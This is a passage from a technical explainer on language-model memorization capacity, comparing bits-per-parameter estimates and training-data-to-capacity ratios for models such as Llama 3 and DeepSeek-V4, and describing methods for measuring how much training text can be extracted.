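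That is more than 100 times the 7 billion parameters that Allen-Zhu and Li thought would be enough for Wikipedia and textbooks. The two estimates cover different collections, and neither comes from a model that memorized its whole collection. Part of the difference comes from training. Lu and colleagues measured storage after 50 to 200 passes through the data, although their results kept improving up to about 1,000. But in the biography experiments, going from 100 exposures to 1,000 only doubled storage. Most of the gap must therefore have other causes, such as the number of obscure entries in Wikidata or how much Allen-Zhu and Li counted as knowledge.

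If larger models know more facts, it should be possible to estimate a model's size from what it knows. Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried this on commercial models with unpublished parameter counts. He wrote 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity, such as what year a museum opened or what field a little-known computer scientist works in. A model can't work out these answers by reasoning. Someone who knows only that an institution was founded between 1500 and 2025 still needs about 9 bits of information to name the year.

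Li calibrated the test on 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. In the revised version of his paper, each tenfold increase in size adds about 15.9 percentage points to the score, and the fit explains 91 per cent of the variation in scores. To check the fit, Li left out one model at a time, fitted the line to the other 92 and predicted the size of the missing model. The typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.48, and 72 per cent were within a factor of 2. But the test put Nemotron-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, at about 490 billion, and Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at about 18 billion.

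With a slope of 15.9 points per tenfold increase in size, an increase of about 5 points in the score doubles the estimated size, so anything besides size that affects the score can badly distort the estimate. This method gives an estimate of about 1.3 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 236 billion for its successor, Opus 4.8. Li doesn't conclude that the model shrank, because Opus 4.8 declines to answer more often and the test gives a refusal no more credit than a wrong answer.

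The original version of the paper gave much more precise figures, including 9.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Sturgeon and Chan (2026) reran the analysis in *Sanity Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* and found two serious problems. The original version subtracted points for wrong answers and stated that a model's score at each level of difficulty could go below zero, but the code raised negative scores to zero. This helped small models, which guess more, and changed the slope of the line used to estimate the largest models' sizes. Sturgeon and Chan also flagged 131 questions, or 9.4 per cent, as ambiguous or wrong, often because two researchers shared a name. Correcting both problems lowered the estimates for the top models from about 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. They took this change as evidence that the method was unreliable, and didn't offer the lower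 figure as the true size.

In his reply, Li accepted the criticism and listed ten combinations of scoring rule and calibration set, which gave estimates for GPT-5.5 ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. He wrote that the method currently "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". His revised version drops the penalty for wrong answers, removes 89 questions and reports ranges, such as 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5.

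Li compared open models of the same size released between 2023 and 2026 and found that newer ones recalled hardly any more obscure facts than older ones. This original result held up under every check that Sturgeon and Chan ran. In the revised version, the gain is 0.13 points a month, too small to distinguish from zero. Over the same period, models of a given size improved greatly on tests of reasoning. Among the mixture-of-experts models he tested, total parameters predicted scores better than active parameters did, which also supports the result from the biographies.

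This is good evidence that factual recall depends fairly consistently on size, but it doesn't confirm a figure of 2 bits per parameter. Li's test measures the share of questions answered correctly, and nobody knows how many bits of fact the models store in total. The test also doesn't show that any of the models are storing as many facts as they can. Models of the same size could also recall similar facts because they were trained on similar text and on each fact about equally often.

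### Does the needed width grow only with the logarithm?

*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* reports that capacity grows logarithmically with width, which seems hard to reconcile with a fixed number of bits per parameter.

The experiment used very small, single-layer transformers. The facts were triples in the form (Paris, capital of, France), but a program picked the object at random from all the entities for each pair of subject and relation. There were three relations, and each entity and relation had its own token. The model read the subject and relation tokens and had to give the right object the highest probability. A run succeeded only if the model got every fact right for 50 steps in a row.

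The researchers looked for the narrowest model that could do this for each dataset, with sizes from 45 to 49,920 facts. Each training step used all the facts, because random batches sometimes caused sudden setbacks that made a wider model necessary. Runs could last up to 40,000 steps, allowing 40 times as many exposures to each fact as the longest biography experiments. An automatic search tried at least 120 combinations of training settings for each dataset size.

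The narrowest successful models had an average width of 3.3 for 45 facts and 19 for 49,920. A logarithmic curve fitted the results well:

$$d = 2.756\,\ln(N + 80.6) - 10.09$$

where *d* is the width and *N* is the number of facts. Statistical tests rejected a straight line and a power law. The paper concludes that the number of parameters grows much more slowly than the number of facts, and that earlier studies found proportional growth because they trained and tuned their models less thoroughly.

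But this conclusion leaves out the embedding table. The paper follows a common convention and counts only the parameters of the attention and MLP layers, about 12*d*² + 15*d* of them. For the largest dataset, that count is 4,617. The dataset had 16,640 entities, so each fact carried log₂ 16,640, or 14.02 bits, and all 49,920 facts carried about 700,000 bits. To store them all, the layers would have to hold 152 bits per parameter, far more than a 32-bit number can contain, so most of the facts must be stored outside those layers.

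The embedding table has one row of *d* parameters for each token, and these models also use it to predict the output. With 16,643 tokens and a width *d* of 19, the table contains about 316,000 parameters, or 99 per cent of the model. Dividing 700,000 bits by the total number of parameters gives 2.18 bits per parameter. The paper also reports this calculation for every dataset size.

| Facts | Average width needed | Share of parameters in the layers | Bits per layer parameter | Bits per parameter, counting all |
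|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 3.3 | 75% | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 360 | 6.7 | 44% | 3.9 | 1.71 |
| 1,560 | 10.3 | 21% | 9.8 | 2.06 |
| 6,240 | 14.3 | 8% | 25.7 | 2.11 |
| 49,920 | 19.0 | 1% | 151.6 | 2.18 |

When every parameter is counted, the figure rises to a little over 2 bits per parameter and stays there. A statistical test rejected the two curves that kept rising, but not the two that levelled off.

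In fact, a fixed number of bits per parameter predicts the logarithm. With *n* entities there are 3*n* facts of log₂ *n* bits each, and in a large dataset nearly all the parameters are in a table of about *n* × *d*. If each parameter holds *c* bits, then

$$3n \log_2 n \approx c\,n\,d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d \approx \frac{3\log_2 n}{c}$$

For 16,640 entities and 2.2 bits per parameter, this gives a width of 19.1, and the experiment found 19. Each new entity adds its own row of parameters, so the width only has to grow with the number of bits in each fact, which increases slowly.

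Another experiment in the paper tests this explanation by keeping the number of facts at 9,216 and changing how many entities and relations they involve. With 9,216 entities and one relation, a width of 6 was enough. With 96 entities and 96 relations, the vocabulary was 48 times smaller, but the model needed a width of 45, and about three quarters of its parameters were in the layers. Yet counting all parameters, the first model stored 2.2 bits per parameter and the second 1.8, so the layers can hold facts about as densely as the table.

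Adding layers has a similar effect. At a width of 8, the largest dataset that a model could memorize rose from 730 facts with one layer to 4,850 with sixteen. The paper describes this growth as slower than proportional, and the number of facts did grow more slowly than the number of layers. But each fact in the larger dataset contains more bits, and more than half of the one-layer model's parameters are outside its layer. Counting all bits and parameters, the models stored about 2.0 bits per parameter with one layer, 2.4 with four and 1.9 with sixteen. The deepest models might have stored more with longer training, since they used most of the time allowed.

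Some models can store more than 2 bits per parameter. When the researchers repeated the width experiment with the newer OLMo-3 design, a width of 6 was enough for 6,240 facts, compared with 14.3 for GPT-2. The OLMo-3 result works out to about 2.7 bits per parameter if the model has separate tables for reading and predicting tokens, and about twice that if it has a single table.

The way a model is trained can also make it appear to store less than it can. When the researchers searched only for the best learning rate and batch size, the layers needed to grow faster than the number of facts. Under the full search, models also used patterns in the data. In one dataset, every relation worked in both directions, as "sibling of" does, so half of the facts followed from the other half, and models could memorize the dataset with a smaller width than they needed for random facts. This advantage disappeared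 with the restricted search.

### Fewer parameters with more digits

In principle, a model can store facts with far fewer parameters. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, prove that a transformer with about √*N* parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, can memorize an arbitrary label for each of *N* input sequences, and that no transformer can do it with fewer. By this rule, a million labels would need only about 1,000 parameters. The result requires the vectors for different tokens to be at least a minimum distance apart. Earlier work shows that without this condition, the number of parameters must grow in proportion to *N*.

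Storing *N* labels in √*N* parameters doesn't break the storage limit, because the number of digits in each parameter can grow. If each label is the result of a coin toss, a million labels contain a million bits, so 1,000 parameters must hold about 1,000 bits each. In general, each of the √*N* parameters needs √*N* bits. As Kajitsuka and Sato point out, the total size of a model is the number of parameters multiplied by the bits in each.

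Proofs of this kind pack many labels into the digits of one very long number and use successive layers to read them out, so the construction needs about √*N* layers. Long numbers alone are not enough, since a single-layer perceptron is limited to 2 bits per parameter however long its numbers are.

Real models store each parameter at a fixed precision. If each parameter takes 16 bits, storing a million random bits requires at least 62,500 parameters. Training would also have to find the right value for every digit. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* describes the square-root bound as much better than the proportional growth seen in experiments. But at a fixed precision, the number of parameters must eventually grow at least in proportion to the number of random facts stored.

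### Comparing the estimates

Most of the well-trained models in these experiments stored between 2 and 4 bits per parameter. Estimates from random tokens were near the top of this range, at about 3.6, and those from facts were near the bottom. Several differences between the experiments could explain this gap. Allen-Zhu and Li count only names and values, although their models also had to learn how to read and write biographies. Their models had 1,000 exposures to each fact, while Tan and colleagues found that storage of random tokens was still growing slowly after many thousands. In the experiments with random triples, a model counted as successful only if it got every fact right, so a model that had stored most of a larger dataset counted as a failure.

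Nobody has yet separated these causes, which would require storing facts and random tokens in the same model with the same training. The figures below 2 bits per parameter come mostly from models with too little training, too much rounding or too much other text to learn from. Song and Ye's figure of 0.785 bits, from tiny models trained with measures against memorization, also belongs in this group. No single constant holds for every model, and a figure for bits per parameter means little without the conditions behind it. In the table, the figures for mixture-of-experts models and for models trained with junk data are the corresponding results divided by the reported loss.

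| Source | What the model stored | Exposures to each item | Precision | Criterion | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 1,000 | 16-bit mixed | Loss on names and values | 2.0 to 2.3 at best |
| Same | Same | 100 | 16-bit mixed | Same | About 1 |
| Same | Same | 1,000 | Rounded to 8 bits | Same | About 2 |
| Same | Same | 1,000 | Rounded to 4 bits | Same | 0.7 |
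| Same, 32 experts | Same | 1,000 | 16-bit mixed | Same | About 1.5 |
| Same, seven eighths junk | Useful biographies only | 100 | 16-bit mixed | Same | As low as 0.05 |
| Same, useful text marked | Useful biographies only | 100 | 16-bit mixed | Same | About 0.5 |
| *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* | Random triples | Up to 40,000 | 16-bit mixed | Every fact correct | 0.72 to 2.19, counting all parameters |
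| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | Varied, over a million steps | 16-bit | Saving in code length | 3.51 on average |
| Same | Same | Same | 32-bit | Same | 3.83 on average |

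## How much larger is the training data than what a model can store?

At 3.6 bits per parameter, near the top of the measured range, Llama 3 8B can hold about 2.9 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. It was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it has 0.0019 bits of capacity per token. That is enough to store one yes-or-no answer for every 520 tokens of training text, or roughly one per page.

The 15 trillion tokens of training text take up 32 terabytes when stored as a list of token numbers, almost 9,000 times the model's capacity. Each number takes 17 bits because the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, gives an average of 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English. At one byte per character, the text takes up about 59 terabytes, over 16,000 times the model's capacity.

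Both ratios exaggerate the gap because they compare text full of predictable words with a capacity measured on unpredictable data. The fair comparison uses the text's code length, which is the number of bits it takes up when compressed using a model's predictions. If a good model needs 2 to 3 bits per token, the corpus comes to between 3.8 and 5.6 terabytes, or 1,000 to 1,600 times what the model can store.

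### Replacing the assumed code length

Published measurements can replace the guess of 2 to 3 bits, but they must be converted first. Different models cut text into tokens of different lengths, so their bits per token are not comparable. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares 31 models by bits per character.

*LLMZip* (2023) gives such figures for LLaMA-7B, an earlier Meta model of nearly the same size. The model needed 0.7101 bits per character on text8, a cleaned-up sample of Wikipedia, where the best conventional compressors needed 1.2 or more. On another text, it needed 0.8426. The second figure may be the better guide to unfamiliar text, since *Llamazip* (2025) describes that text as probably absent from LLaMA's training data. At 3.94 characters per token, the two figures equal 2.8 and 3.3 bits per token. At those rates,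 the compressed corpus would take up 5.2 to 6.2 terabytes, or about 1,460 to 1,730 times the model's capacity.

This is still an estimate, because nobody has compressed the full text. About a quarter of Llama 3's training tokens are mathematical and reasoning text and 17 per cent are code, which may be easier or harder to predict than Wikipedia. The ratio also depends on how the compressor is set up. *Llamazip*, which also builds its compressor on LLaMA, reports an average of 2.07 bits per character, and at that rate the ratio would be over 4,000. Longer context would lower the ratio, because a model predicts better with more preceding text. Huang and colleagues gave every model the same 1,900 tokens of context to keep the comparison fair, while Meta trained Llama 3 on sequences of 8,192 tokens.

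A better predictor would shorten the code, but not by nearly enough. When Delétang and colleagues compressed Wikipedia with two Chinchilla models, the 70-billion-parameter model used only 19 per cent fewer bits than the 7-billion-parameter one. The code for Llama 3 8B's training text would have to be more than 99.9 per cent shorter to fit in the model.

Morris and colleagues give the size of this corpus as 7 terabytes, or 3.7 bits per token, but don't explain where the number came from. It cannot be the raw size. A language model needs close to 3.7 bits to encode a token, so 7 terabytes would be a reasonable figure for the corpus after compression.

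### What the count proves

Morris and colleagues also prove an inequality that makes the counting argument exact. If a dataset consists of *n* independent samples from one source, then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{mem}_U(X_i,\hat\Theta,\Theta) \;\le\; \mathrm{mem}_U(X,\hat\Theta,\Theta) \;\le\; H(\hat\Theta)$$

The left side adds up the unintended memorization of each sample. The right side is the information in the trained model, which can't exceed the size of its file, so the bound doesn't depend on the estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter. The file takes 16 gigabytes in half precision. Even if every bit of every parameter held training data, the text would need at least 330 times as much space. The inequality applies only approximately to real documents, which are not independent because they quote and copy one another.

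A model's total capacity limits how much it can store per passage on average. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that average is about 0.1 bits for a 50-token passage, which takes 140 to 166 bits to encode. But a model need not divide its capacity evenly. If it used all of its capacity on exact copies, it could hold about 10 billion tokens of text at 2.8 bits each. That is less than 0.07 per cent of the corpus, but it equals about 100,000 books of 100,000 tokens. No real model could do this, because it would have no capacity left for the knowledge of English needed to encode text at 2.8 bits per token. Still, the capacity limit doesn't rule out that a model has stored a particular book.

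### The ratio for larger models

The ratio of text to capacity depends on three numbers:

$$\frac{\text{information in the text}}{\text{capacity}} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{parameters}} \times \frac{\text{bits per token}}{\text{bits per parameter}}$$

On the figures above, the second fraction is close to 1, so the ratio is nearly the same as the number of training tokens per parameter. Llama 3 8B has 1,875 tokens per parameter, which is unusually many. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla scaling laws estimate how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more text. Willison, in *Andrej Karpathy's Llama 3 review*, reports Karpathy's observation that 15 trillion tokens is 75 times what those laws suggest for a model with 8 billion parameters. With the suggested 200 billion tokens, the training text would have been only about 20 times the model's capacity.

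Meta deliberately went far past that point. Training a small model for longer costs more at the start, but the model is cheap to run afterwards, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that it performs better than a compute-optimal model with the same running cost. The gap of more than a thousand times therefore reflects a decision about running costs and isn't typical of language models.

For a model with a trillion parameters, however, the same 15 trillion tokens would be 8 to 13 times the model's capacity if each token took 2 to 3 bits, and 12 to 14 times at the measured code lengths. Recent models are trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the larger with 1.6 trillion parameters and 33 trillion training tokens. Its successor, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), is less than half that size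 but was trained on 45 trillion tokens, which include images.

The table assumes 3.6 bits per parameter and 2.8 to 3.3 bits per token for every model. DeepSeek's tokens may differ in length from Meta's, so the estimates in its rows are rougher. The count for V4.1-Flash covers only text data, which makes up seven eighths of its training data.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Capacity | Text divided by capacity |
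|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 3.6 GB | 1,460 to 1,730 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | 32 GB | 170 to 200 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 182 GB | 30 to 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 32 trillion | 113 | 128 GB | 88 to 104 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 748 billion | 39 trillion (text only) | 53 | 337 GB | 41 to 49 |
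| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 21 | 720 GB | 16 to 19 |

On these figures, V4-Pro could store 5 or 6 per cent of its training text word for word, if it stored nothing else. A sixteenfold gap still means that most of the text can't be in the model, but it is a much weaker basis for claiming that the model had no room to do something.

The two V4 models trained on nearly the same number of tokens, but the larger answered 55.2 per cent of the questions in SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, while the smaller answered 30.1 per cent. Their scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of hard reasoning problems, were much closer, at 87.5 and 86.9. *DeepSeek-V4* attributes the smaller model's weaker knowledge to its parameter count. Size can't be the whole explanation, because an older DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters scored only 28.3 per cent on the same factual test, slightly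 below the smaller V4 model, which has 284 billion.

### Experts and precision

The DeepSeek models are mixtures of experts. Each layer of V4-Pro has 384 experts that tokens can be routed to, plus one that every token passes through, and the model uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token. Training computation depends mostly on the parameters in use, while capacity depends mainly on the total, as the biography experiments showed. A developer can therefore add experts to increase storage with little extra computation per token. This is why V4-Pro has 21 training tokens per parameter in total but 673 per active parameter.

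Those experiments also found that ordinary models stored 1.3 to 1.5 times as much per parameter as mixtures of experts. Applying that difference to V4-Pro raises its ratio from 16–19 to 21–29. This is an extrapolation, since V4-Pro uses 3 per cent of its parameters at a time, about a third of the share used by the models in the experiments.

Precision is a more serious problem for the 3.6-bit figure. DeepSeek stores the routed experts of its V4 models in a 4-bit format. The dimensions in the report imply that these experts contain about 97 per cent of V4-Pro's parameters, so storing 3.6 bits of training data in each parameter would use about nine tenths of the available space. Experiments have achieved far less. Models rounded to 4 bits after training kept only 0.7 bits of fact per parameter, which would put V4-Pro's ratio of training data to capacity between 80 and 100. DeepSeek trains its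 experts further to adapt them to the low precision, which should preserve more. At 2 bits per parameter, the ratio would be 29 to 34.

Of V4.1-Flash's 748 billion parameters, 196 billion belong to Engram, a component built specifically for storage. Engram is a set of tables from which the model looks up entries using only the tokens in its input, so the lookup doesn't need any computation from earlier layers. Excluding Engram's parameters would raise the model's ratio of training data to storage capacity from 41–49 to 55–66.

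### Duplicates, repeated passes and generated text

The number of training tokens also overstates how much information the text contains. A language model compresses a passage using only the text in its context, so it encodes a repeated document in full even if the first copy appeared a million pages earlier. A better code would point to the first copy. Specifying a position among 15 trillion tokens takes 44 bits, and the length of the copy takes perhaps another 10, compared with 2,800 bits or more for encoding a 1,000-token document again.

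Developers remove many duplicates before training. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta kept only the latest version of each web page, removed near-duplicate documents, and then deleted any line that appeared more than six times within a group of 30 million documents. Because this last rule applies to each group separately, a line that appears six times in every group would survive. A corpus of 15 billion documents, a plausible size, would have 500 groups, so the line could appear 3,000 times.

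Repeated passes have a similar effect, because a developer's token count usually includes them. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* mentions epoch counts, the number of times training goes through a given source, when describing how DeepSeek merged its text and image data. If V4-Pro had been trained on each text four times on average, its 33 trillion tokens would include about 8 trillion tokens of distinct text, with only 4 to 5 times as much information as the model can store. With the same repetition, Llama 3 8B's ratio would still be about 400. A realistic amount of repetition could bring the information in the data close to the capacity of a trillion-parameter model, but not of a small one.

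Text written by other models is harder to count. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes filtering out the output of weaker models and poor machine translations, which its developers regard as "implicit duplication" because such text mostly restates existing information. A lossless code can't treat it as duplication, though, because a model chooses among possible words at random, and recovering the exact text requires a record of every choice. A thousand paraphrases of an encyclopedia article therefore take up about a thousand times as many bits as one paraphrase, while the number of facts stays the same. Counted in facts rather than bits, the gap between the training data and what a model can store is much smaller than any figure in the table, but nobody has measured how much smaller.

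These effects all reduce the amount of information to be stored, while the number of exposures affects how much of it a model stores. After 100 exposures, the best models in the biography experiments had stored about 1 bit of fact per parameter. At that rate, the ratio would be 5,200 to 6,200 for Llama 3 8B and 58 to 68 for V4-Pro. Most web pages appear far fewer than 100 times, especially after developers remove duplicates. A model could still accumulate many bits by storing a little from each of a huge number of passages, so a low number of exposures doesn't prove that its capacity is unused. But 3.6 bits per parameter is a generous assumption for ordinary training, and the true ratio for specific details of the text is probably higher than the table suggests.

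### A two-part code

People sometimes describe a model as a compressed copy of its training data. If that means a file from which someone can recover the data, then the model is only one part of it. The other part is the remainder, the bits needed to correct the model's predictions wherever they are not certain. A code that consists of a model followed by the remainder is called a two-part code, and its length is

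$$L_{\text{two-part}}(D) = L(\theta) + L(D \mid \theta)$$

where *L*(θ) is the size of the parameters and *L*(*D* | θ) is the code length of the data under the model. For Llama 3 8B and its training text, the first term is 16 gigabytes and the second is 5,200 to 6,200 gigabytes. Together they take up about a tenth of the space of the original text, and the parameters account for 0.3 per cent of that tenth. Even for V4-Pro, with about 0.8 terabytes of parameters and 12 to 14 terabytes of remainder, the share is only 6 per cent or so.

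The table gives the full results of Delétang and colleagues for one gigabyte of Wikipedia, a case where the text is much smaller than the model. It lists the compressed size as a percentage of the original, without and with the model's parameters counted.

| Compressor | Parameters | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | none | 32.3 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 (the method used by 7zip) | none | 23.0 | 23.0 |
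| Small transformer | 3.2 million | 17.0 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla 1B | 1 billion | 11.3 | 211.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 8.9 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla 7B | 7 billion | 10.2 | 1,410.2 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 70 billion | 8.3 | 14,008.3 |

When the parameters count towards the compressed size, the small transformer trained on the first tenth of the same file gives the best result. The larger models predict better, but the space they save on one gigabyte of text doesn't make up for their size. Chinchilla 70B takes up 140 gigabytes and saves 14.7 per cent of the text's original size compared with LZMA2, so it would need about 950 gigabytes of text to break even. Compared with Chinchilla 7B, it saves only another 1.9 per cent and would need 6.6 terabytes to make up for its extra size. Both calculations assume that further text compresses as well as Wikipedia did.

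Later work has mostly left the parameters out. *Llamazip* excludes model size from its comparison, and Huang and colleagues say that strictly it should count, but that its effect becomes negligible once a model compresses enough text. That is true for Llama 3's training data, where the parameters add 0.3 per cent, but not for small test files. LLaMA-7B takes up 14 gigabytes in half precision and text8 has 100 million characters, so counting the model would raise the 0.71 bits per character in *LLMZip* to more than 1,100.

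Delétang and colleagues also compressed images and recorded speech, which the Chinchilla models had almost certainly never been trained on. Chinchilla 70B reduced patches of photographs to 48.0 per cent of their size and speech to 21.0 per cent, compared with 58.5 per cent for the image format PNG and 30.3 per cent for the audio format FLAC. (These figures come from the paper's table. Its abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4 and 16.4 per cent.) The small transformers trained only on Wikipedia made the images about twice as large. So at least some of Chinchilla's compression comes from finding patterns in its input, rather than from stored training data.

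### A prequential code

A prequential code lets a receiver obtain the trained model without being sent its parameters. The sender and the receiver begin with the same untrained network and the same training program. The sender encodes the first batch of text with the untrained network, which takes many bits, around 17 per token, because the network cannot yet predict which token comes next. The receiver decodes the batch, and both sides then train their networks on it in exactly the same way. The sender encodes the second batch with the slightly improved network, both sides train again, and so on to the end of the text. The receiver then has the full text and an exact copy of the trained model.

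If θₜ₋₁ is the model after training on everything before batch *t*, the length of the message is

$$L_{\text{preq}}(D) = \sum_{t} -\log_2 P_{\theta_{t-1}}(x_t)$$

plus the size of the training program, which is small. For a single pass through the data, this sum is the area under the curve of training loss. Later passes cost nothing, because the receiver already has the text and can train on it again. The drawback is that decoding means repeating the whole training run, which is why Delétang and colleagues chose the two-part code for their experiments. They cite a finding by Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier that the prequential code is shorter for networks with far more parameters than their data would seem to justify.

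The prequential code won't be shorter for every model. The two-part code includes the parameters, while the prequential code needs extra bits because predictions are worse early in training. For Llama 3 8B, the parameters add 0.0085 bits per training token to the two-part code, or 16 gigabytes in total. If the loss averaged 0.05 bits per token above its final value over a single pass, the prequential code would be 94 gigabytes longer than the remainder alone, so the two-part code would be shorter. For V4-Pro, the same average excess would add about 200 gigabytes to the prequential code, while the parameters would add about 800 to the two-part code, so the prequential code would be shorter.

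Both codes recover the text exactly, but only the two-part code includes the model. In the prequential code, the message is the compressed text, and the receiver obtains the trained model by decoding it. In the two-part code, the model shortens the rest of the file but doesn't replace it. A developer who publishes a model publishes neither the prequential message nor the rest of the two-part file, so it is hard to call the parameters themselves a compressed copy of the text.

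### Testing the "blurry JPEG"

Chiang's comparison is consistent with this point, because a JPEG isn't an exact copy either. The JPEG format divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and keeps a rounded description of each. Details are lost, but the file still contains some information about every block. Whether a language model can keep some information about every part of its training text depends on how much it can store.

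A 12-megapixel photograph uses 36 megabytes uncompressed. Shrinking it by the ratio between Llama 3 8B's training text and its capacity would leave 2.2 kilobytes, or less than a tenth of a bit for each 8-by-8-pixel block. That is too little for even a blurred version of every block, so any format would have to keep a few blocks and drop the rest, or keep only what the blocks have in common. Shrinking it by V4-Pro's ratio would leave 200 kilobytes, or 8.5 bits per block, which is enough for a rough but recognizable JPEG. Chiang imagined keeping the Web in one per cent of its original space. V4-Pro's capacity is 0.55 per cent of the raw size of its training text, and Llama 3 8B's is 0.006 per cent.

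On size alone, the comparison with a JPEG fails for the small model but is possible for the very large one. It is also weak for both models because a JPEG file describes only one picture, while a model uses the same parameters to predict texts that nobody had written when it was trained. Capacity used for grammar, arithmetic or the usual form of a news report is unavailable for storing particular pages, so the model doesn't keep most of their specific detail.

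In arithmetic coding, the decoder reproduces the original text if it is given the right remainder. If it is given random bits instead, it produces text drawn at random according to the model's probabilities, which is how a chatbot writes when nothing alters those probabilities.

Chiang's account of fluent errors fits this quite well. Suppose a model has learned enough about an obscure museum to narrow its founding date down to 32 equally likely years. The 5 bits needed to identify the right year were in the remainder. If the model has to name a year, it picks one of the 32 at random and is wrong 31 times out of 32 on average. The sentence containing the year is still fluent, because the model predicts grammar and phrasing well. A JPEG that has lost detail looks blurred, whereas the model replaces the lost detail with a specific, invented one. The errors of Chiang's photocopier were also legible,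 but they came from reused labels, while the model may name a different year each time.

But a passage that the model predicts almost perfectly has hardly any remainder to lose, so random bits will often reproduce it. The average over 15 trillion tokens doesn't show how many such passages there are.

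## How much training text can be recovered from a model?

Researchers find the passages that a model predicts almost perfectly by prompting it and comparing its output with the training data. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this method on GPT-2 in the first study to extract training text from a large language model. They recovered hundreds of passages but also collected many false alarms. For example, GPT-2 gave very high probability to texts that counted from 1 to 100 or repeated "I love you". A good model can continue such texts without having stored them.

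According to Cooper and colleagues' *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Carlini's group dealt with the false alarms by scoring each text a second time, using either a smaller model or the compression program zlib. The group kept only the texts that were much more probable under GPT-2 than expected from this second score. Morris and colleagues later based their definition of unintended memorization on a similar comparison.

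### The standard test

Carlini and another group of colleagues studied extraction more systematically in 2023. They took passages known to be in the training data, prompted the model with the first 50 to 500 tokens of each, and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. Models reproduced more passages when the model was larger, when the passage appeared more often in the training data, and when the prompt was longer. A longer prompt doesn't change the model's parameters but gives more information about which passage to continue, so the test doesn't measure storage alone.

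Most studies now use a 50-token prompt and a 50-token ending, each about 37 words long. Researchers need the training passage to run this test, because the first half of the passage is the prompt. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues asked what someone without the training data could recover. They counted a training passage as extractable if such a person could construct any prompt that made the model output it. They were also the first to extract training data at large scale from a commercial model, an early version of ChatGPT. The standard test is usually better for measuring how much a model has stored, since an outsider may never find the right prompt for a passage that the model can reproduce.

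### Why one answer is not enough

The standard test normally uses greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. The same prompt then always gives the same output, and the passage either matches or doesn't. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) show how the test can miss a passage that the model has clearly memorized.

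One example is a training passage given to Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. For the first 36 tokens of the 50-token ending, the right token was always the most probable. The 37th was the second most probable, so greedy decoding chose a different token, and the output diverged from the original. If it had chosen the right token there, every remaining right token would also have been the most probable. The greedy test counts this passage as a failure, but drawing each token at random from the 40 most probable produces the whole ending 16.2 per cent of the time. At that probability, encoding all 50 tokens takes only 2.6 bits.

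Hayes and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a probability. If a model produces a passage with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

To see the passage with probability *q*, someone needs

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-q)}{\log(1-p)}$$

attempts. For the Pythia example, 17 attempts give a 95 per cent chance of success. Nobody has to make the attempts to find this out. The model can score the true ending in a single pass, and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens gives *p*. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula on 250 Wikipedia passages by generating 1,000 outputs for each, and the results agreed with it. They also found that greedy decoding misses more in larger models and for passages that appear more often in the training data.

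Later studies often count a passage as extracted if the model gives its 50-token ending a probability of at least 0.001. This is still a demanding standard. The average probability per token must be at least 0.87, and the whole ending must take no more than 10 bits to encode, compared with 140 to 166 bits for ordinary text at the code lengths used earlier. The model can rank the correct token below first place at most nine times, because a lower-ranked token has a probability of at most 1/2, and ten of them would bring the product below 0.001.

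### Copies with small differences

Requiring an exact match also excludes text that any reader would call a copy, such as a novel with one comma changed. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* counts an output as near-verbatim if at most five edits would turn it into the original, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token.

The paper illustrates the difference with a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 1 13B. The model produced the exact ending with probability 0.143. Greedy decoding produced a slightly different ending with probability 0.148, and a third version had a probability of 0.067. All three are near-verbatim copies, so the probability of producing any of the three is 0.358.

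Adding up the probabilities of every acceptable version of a passage is impossible in practice, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, changing two of the 50 tokens gives more than a trillion variants. Drawing random outputs and counting the matches gives an estimate instead, but when the probability is near 0.001, a reliable estimate takes about 100,000 outputs per passage.

The paper uses a method called beam search instead. At each step, the program keeps the 20 most probable partial endings and extends each with its 40 most probable next tokens. At the last step it keeps all the extensions, up to 800 complete endings, and adds up the probabilities of those within five edits of the original. This takes about as much computation as drawing 20 random outputs. The search can miss some endings that qualify, so the sum is a lower bound on the true probability that the model produces one.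 For the *Gatsby* passage the sum was 0.716, five times the probability of the exact ending.

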